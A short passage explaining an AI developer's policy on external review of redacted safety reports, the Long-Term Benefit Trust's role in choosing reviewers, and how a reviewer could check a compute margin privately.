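The policy requires a full external review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can also require a review, public or private. A margin matters most before a model reaches a threshold, so a developer that relies on one should arrange a review by then, without waiting for a request. The reviewer could recalculate the margin from the training records and publish only whether the result is within, say, 0.1 OOM (a factor of about 1.26) of the developer's.
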